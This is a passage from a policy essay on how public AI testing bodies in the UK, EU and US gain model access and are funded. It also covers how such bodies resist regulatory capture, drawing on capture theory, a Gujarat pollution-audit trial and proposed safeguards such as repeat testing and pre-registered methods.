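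Voluntary access gives a company some power over the institute testing it, because the company can refuse to share its next model. The institute's early publications were cautious. In May 2024 it reported that five language models were all easy to manipulate, but it identified them only by colours and did not name the companies that made them. (The Veterans Affairs team also concealed the names of the eye-screening products.) The institute had said earlier that year, in a description of its approach, that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It planned to publish only some results and to leave out commercial secrets and material that could harm national security.

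By 2026 the institute was willing to name a company in an unwelcome result. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports that two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The institute also disclosed that a mistake in its test setup had given the models more initial access than intended. This disclosure is a good sign because it weakens the headline result. The report also states that the models' safeguards were off and that nobody was defending the network.

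However, the report supported the "Critical" rating for hacking ability that OpenAI had already given both models, so it did not bring the institute into conflict with the company. A result showing that a company had understated a danger would be a harder test of the institute's independence. Still, the British government published a serious finding about new American models when the American centre had published no model assessment for months.

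British ministers have also changed their institute's direction, without needing a vote in Parliament. In February 2025 Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study criminal uses of AI.

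The institute's leaders have close ties to the rest of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, in September 2025. Transformer describes these ties as a strength, because ministers and security agencies listen to the institute's findings. The ties would also give a prime minister who wanted to delay an awkward report a direct contact at the institute. There seems to be no public evidence that this has happened. So far, the institute may have been free to publish mainly because ministers found its work useful.

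### The European power to demand access

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which set it up in early 2024. It supervises companies under the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. They require developers who offer these models in the EU to document how they built and tested them.

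Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents from the developer. Article 92 goes further and allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. It can do so in either of two situations:

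- The documents it has received are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists that the Act established.

The office can test the model itself or through independent experts whom the Commission appoints. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fine for refusing. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million for keeping the testers out. Neither the American nor the British institute can impose a comparable penalty.

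The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began only on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. No compulsory evaluation seems to have become public since then. One could still have started in private, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and doesn't oblige them to announce a request for access. The office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it makes a formal request, and a company that knows it could be fined may cooperate at that stage. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

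Much of the system still relies on voluntary agreement. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act, whereas a company that stays out of the American agreements has no similar duty to the testing centre.

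Compulsory access deals with participation bias better than an invitation does, at least for models on the European market. But it doesn't keep test data secret, because questions sent through an API still reach the developer. The Act's wording about other technical means might cover a secure enclave, but the office would still need engineers who could operate one.

The office has a firmer legal basis than its counterparts, but it is no more independent of politics. It is a department of the Commission, whose members are politicians, and they could decide that testing a powerful American company's models was not worth a dispute with the US government. Such a dispute is plausible because the American centre has been instructed to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. If the EU demanded access to an American model, the centre might help the company object, even though it tests the same company's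 models in the US.

Article 92 of the AI Act helps the AI Office find out whether a company is obeying the law. The Act doesn't create a public ranking, and the office can keep much of what it learns confidential. The Act also doesn't provide for routine government testing before a model's release. The American and British institutes get access before release through voluntary agreements, often with the model's safeguards switched off. A company that has agreed to help may also explain how its model works, which is hard to compel with a fine.

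## Who can bend a public testing body, and what protects it

The theory of how public bodies go wrong deals mainly with pressure from companies. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation, and that it mainly serves their interests. Only the state can compel people, so an industry that can steer the state's powers can obtain subsidies, weaken substitute products, fix prices or keep out new competitors. Stigler thought most industries would prefer keeping out competitors to receiving cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the money. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

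Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but it became the standard reference for the idea. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that later writers diagnosed capture far too easily, often just because an industry had benefited from a rule. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

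- Say what the public interest is, in a form that evidence could prove wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it.

NIST once prohibited face recognition vendors from using its name in advertising but now lets them advertise their test results. The change suits the vendors, but nobody seems to have shown that they pressed for it or that it harmed the public, so it doesn't meet the demanding standard for capture.

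Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government abolished or replaced the regulation. They expect weak capture to be common.

### Four sources of pressure

**Access.** If a company threatens to withhold its next model and the host softens a report in response, that is capture in the strict sense. If the host softens the report because it fears such a threat, but the company hasn't made one, the strict definition doesn't apply, though readers are equally misled. Companies can also weaken a test by making it hard to carry out properly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that AI developers have withheld details of their models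 from outside evaluators and given them very little time.

Homeland Security pays for part of NIST's face recognition testing and supplies images, and IBM and Amazon donated the computers for the mammography challenge. A sponsor can influence a test just by choosing what to pay for. Carpenter and Moss write mostly about regulated industries but accept that other interest groups can capture a public body too. A sponsor's influence would therefore count as capture if it deliberately steered the test against the public interest.

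**Staff.** Few people can test advanced AI models, and many of those who can have worked for the companies that make the models. Paul Christiano, the US testing centre's head of AI safety, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and AI company staff, who often share the same views about which risks matter. Carpenter and Moss call it cultural capture only when companies deliberately lead officials to see problems as the industry does. Banning former company staff would remove much of the available expertise. Kalkar and colleagues support a narrower rule that would keep people off a test if they or their close relatives own shares in the company.

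A minister who delays a report for the government's own reasons has interfered with the testing body, but this is not industry capture. It would be capture if a company had asked for the delay. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that AI developers can lobby the president directly, and that some have donated to him or to projects connected with him. Capture through the White House is therefore plausible. But no public evidence shows that a company asked for the reported pause in the US testing centre's publications, so the pause is better described as political interference.

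Companies have less to gain from influencing a host that can neither approve nor ban products than from influencing a regulator. NIST's face recognition test can't keep a rival off the market, which Stigler saw as the main benefit of controlling a regulator. A company can still gain a good reputation or the appearance of being supervised. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Carpenter and Moss warn that the letter shows only what Olney expected. Still, an AI company could have the same reason to welcome a friendly and harmless tester.

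### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on how to keep a tester honest comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a study conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

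The trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings, on unannounced visits that usually took place within a couple of weeks.
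4. In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the rest 35,000 or 40,000, which kept the average the same.

A 20% chance of a check is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If the checks are independent and an auditor falsifies ten readings, there is an 89% chance that the colleges will repeat at least one of those readings (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings were false passes. The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

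The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, compared with under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

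The researchers tested all four changes as a package, so they can't tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they did not assign it at random. They also warn that the checkers might collude with the auditors over a longer period.

The results apply most directly to private AI evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues write that AI companies mostly decide whether outsiders may test their models, and sometimes choose and pay the testers. They compare this to the credit ratings that banks bought before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Public hosts already avoid that problem, since NIST's staff earn the same whether a product does well or badly. Public hosts could adopt Gujarat's repeat check, in which a second laboratory reruns a random share of the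 tests and reports to somebody other than the host.

A disagreement between two AI tests is harder to interpret than one between two pollution readings, because the pollution auditors and the colleges used the same standard procedures. DeepSeek and the US testing centre got different scores for V4 on the same public benchmark, perhaps because they ran the test differently. The second laboratory would therefore have to use the host's exact setup for the scores to be comparable.

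Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while few organisations can test the largest AI models. The factories faced a regulator that could penalise them. A more accurate AI benchmark would give buyers better information, but developers might not improve their products unless buyers acted on it.

The trial provides no evidence about political pressure, because the state regulator was a partner in it. Random assignment stops a factory from choosing its auditor, but a politician could still put pressure on whoever runs the draw and the central fund.

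### NIST's budget

Congress funds NIST mainly through a yearly spending law (House Science Committee, 2026). The president proposes a budget and Congress decides. The administration then reviews NIST's spending plan, which gives it another chance to influence what the agency does. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) and two other presentations (NIST, 2026; NIST). The totals leave out projects that individual members of Congress requested.

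| Fiscal year and stage | Laboratory programmes | NIST total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | 857.2 | 1,157.0 |
| 2026, president's request | 707.2 | 832.0 |
| 2026, enacted | 843.9 | 1,183.9 |
| 2027, president's request | 729.2 | 854.0 |
| 2027, House draft | 725.4 | 1,025.2 |

Congress rejected most of the cut proposed for the laboratories in 2026. Congress's protection looked weaker in June 2026, when the House draft for 2027 gave the laboratories slightly less than the president requested and instead restored a programme for manufacturers.

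NIST lost about 420 employees in 2025, according to one of its budget presentations. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows research positions falling from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026.

These losses are hard to trace to particular tests because the submission's summary tables list broad fields, not individual programmes. The 2025 pause in face recognition testing was for new computers and images. TREC now has fewer tracks and asks organisers to plan for judging without NIST's help. No public document seems to link these changes to the staff losses, though they are what one would expect from an agency unsure of its budget.

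The 2027 request would raise the AI budget line from $56 million to $73 million. The whole $17 million increase would go to the US testing centre, whose share would rise from $11 million to $28 million. The rest of the AI line would stay at $45 million, slightly less after inflation. If NIST pays for its AI Technology Evaluation from that $45 million, the request would add no money for the service, through which NIST hopes to run hundreds of tests.

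Gates and Szakal say the extra money would help the centre to promote worldwide use of American AI, support America's "technological and marketplace dominance", test commercial systems and analyse Chinese models. Money tied to such aims can leave even a well-funded agency with little freedom to choose what it measures.

The overall cuts, by contrast, have little to do with testing. Government Executive (2026) quotes the White House's complaint that NIST had funded teaching materials promoting "a radical climate agenda". A test can therefore lose funding because of a dispute over its agency's unrelated work.

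### Other ways to pay

Money from a sponsoring agency can protect a test from cuts to its host's budget. If Homeland Security pays for NIST's face recognition testing, a cut to NIST's budget need not stop it. But sponsors pay for what they need, so a test that no agency needs may have no sponsor. The Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution, takes money from both the government and vehicle makers, but keeps the committees that choose and review research separate from its sponsors and from each other.

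With user fees, the companies that want a product tested pay for the testing. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of new drugs since 1992. Fee income grows with demand, so a busy host can hire more staff, but a host that depends on fees has a reason to keep its customers. That reason is stronger for a voluntary AI test than for a drug review that companies need before they can sell. Fees would also be a bigger burden for a university group than for Google.

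A levy is safer because companies have to pay it whether or not they like their results. Public companies and brokers in the United States fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. The board can take legal action against those that don't pay, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. If the five companies that have signed agreements with the US testing centre had to cover the $28 million requested for it, each would pay an average of $5.6 million. But with so few payers, each would have a lot of influence if it lobbied Congress to cut the levy.

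Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory levy on AI companies to pay for independent evaluators. One body would license the evaluators, and a separately governed fund would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeat tests, which neither the payers nor the original evaluator could veto. (The proposal would also create a great deal of work for the evaluation field, and all four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation.)

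A reserve would help public hosts too, and could have funded CASP when its grant lapsed. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, so the company can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. But the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

### Safeguards and their costs

A law establishing the US testing centre, such as the AI Security and Innovation Act, would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the centre, as Transformer argues. The bill would allow spending of at most $20 million a year, less than the president requested for 2027, because a House rule prevented its supporters from proposing more. Even that amount would not be guaranteed, because Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

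A law could also make the wrong duties permanent, since a later director couldn't drop the centre's present task of opposing burdensome foreign regulation if Congress wrote it into law. Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. It could move to the Energy Department, but Transformer notes that this department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the move might only replace one conflict of interest with another.

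**A fixed term** would make it harder to remove a director after four days, provided the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. It would also make an incompetent director harder to remove. Limits on dismissal are vulnerable to legal challenge in the United States, where the Supreme Court in 2020 struck down one that protected the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

A duty to publish every result by a deadline would stop companies and ministers from quietly blocking results. But companies that voluntarily lend unreleased models might stop lending them, and some results could help attackers. A workable rule could let the host withhold details if it announced that it had done so, named the official who decided and set a date for reviewing the decision. Kalkar and colleagues suggest publishing a short statement of each result and its limits, and giving the full report only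 to the company and the supervising body. That protects trade secrets but gives buyers much less information than NIST's face recognition reports do.

**Methods announced in advance.** Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record the question, the model version and the methods before testing begins, and to explain any later change. This would have answered the doubts about how the US testing centre chose its nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4. But developers can practise for a test they know about. To avoid this, the host could publish only a hash of its plan on the day the plan is settled, then release the plan with the results. Anyone could then recompute the hash to confirm that the plan had not changed.

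Outside auditors could check a hidden test for mistakes by reading only a small part of it. If 10% of a test's 3,000 items are faulty, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one faulty item, and the auditors would see less than 2% of the test. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, so the host should retire those 50 items afterwards.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies the same principle to the government's classified tests of AI hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict other work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. But the Defense Department would choose them, which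 makes them a better check on mistakes than on political pressure. Their assessments would also use up part of the government's 30 days of early access to a model.

**Several hosts.** A government will find it harder to bury a result if another country's institute holds the same data. Several hosts can also compare their findings, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3. But if companies can choose among hosts, they will tend to choose the most lenient, as Carpenter and Moss describe banks doing with their regulators. More hosts also means more copies of the secret questions, unless each host writes its own.

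All these safeguards add procedure, which can be expensive. Stigler cites an estimate that federal reviews, including the delays they caused, raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5% to 6%. If an AI test is delayed by a few months, its results may describe a model that has already been replaced.

### The case against a permanent or compulsory tester

Making a test compulsory stops companies from staying away, but it also creates the prize that Stigler described. Once companies need a test result to sell their products, established companies gain from a test that newcomers can't afford or pass. They can pursue one without bribing anyone, by offering their engineers' help in designing a thorough and expensive test.

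Companies will spend more on passing a test when a pass is worth more, and some American laws and bills already reward, protect or require private verification. In Connecticut, a company that passes a check by a state-approved evaluator can use the result as evidence in a civil case. A draft federal bill would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they deliberately did wrong. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028.

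Companies can also try to keep a compulsory test weak. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for an industry getting rules loosened against the public interest. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The government could not use the bill to act on most everyday failures of AI products. Still, drafting a bill is ordinary lobbying, and such a high threshold may be defensible for emergency powers.

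Permanence also has a drawback, because a host may keep running a test after it has stopped being useful. CASP and TREC avoid this by replacing old tasks with new ones, but a law that named particular benchmarks would slow such changes. A better law would protect the host and its duty to publish, and let individual tests expire unless the host can justify renewing them.

Carpenter and Moss would object to treating the risk of capture as a reason to have no public tester, because a regulator under some industry influence can still do more good than harm. That defence is weaker for a test host, whose only product is information that people trust. If a skewed test persuades a hospital to buy a dangerous product, the hospital would have been better off with no test. A compulsory test therefore needs stronger safeguards than a voluntary one, and needs them before companies' sales depend on the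 results.

A purchasing rule, such as one the NHS could adopt for eye-screening software, would bring part of the benefit with less compulsion, because a company that refused the test could still sell to other customers. The health service could also stop relying on a captured or outdated test without waiting for a change in the law.
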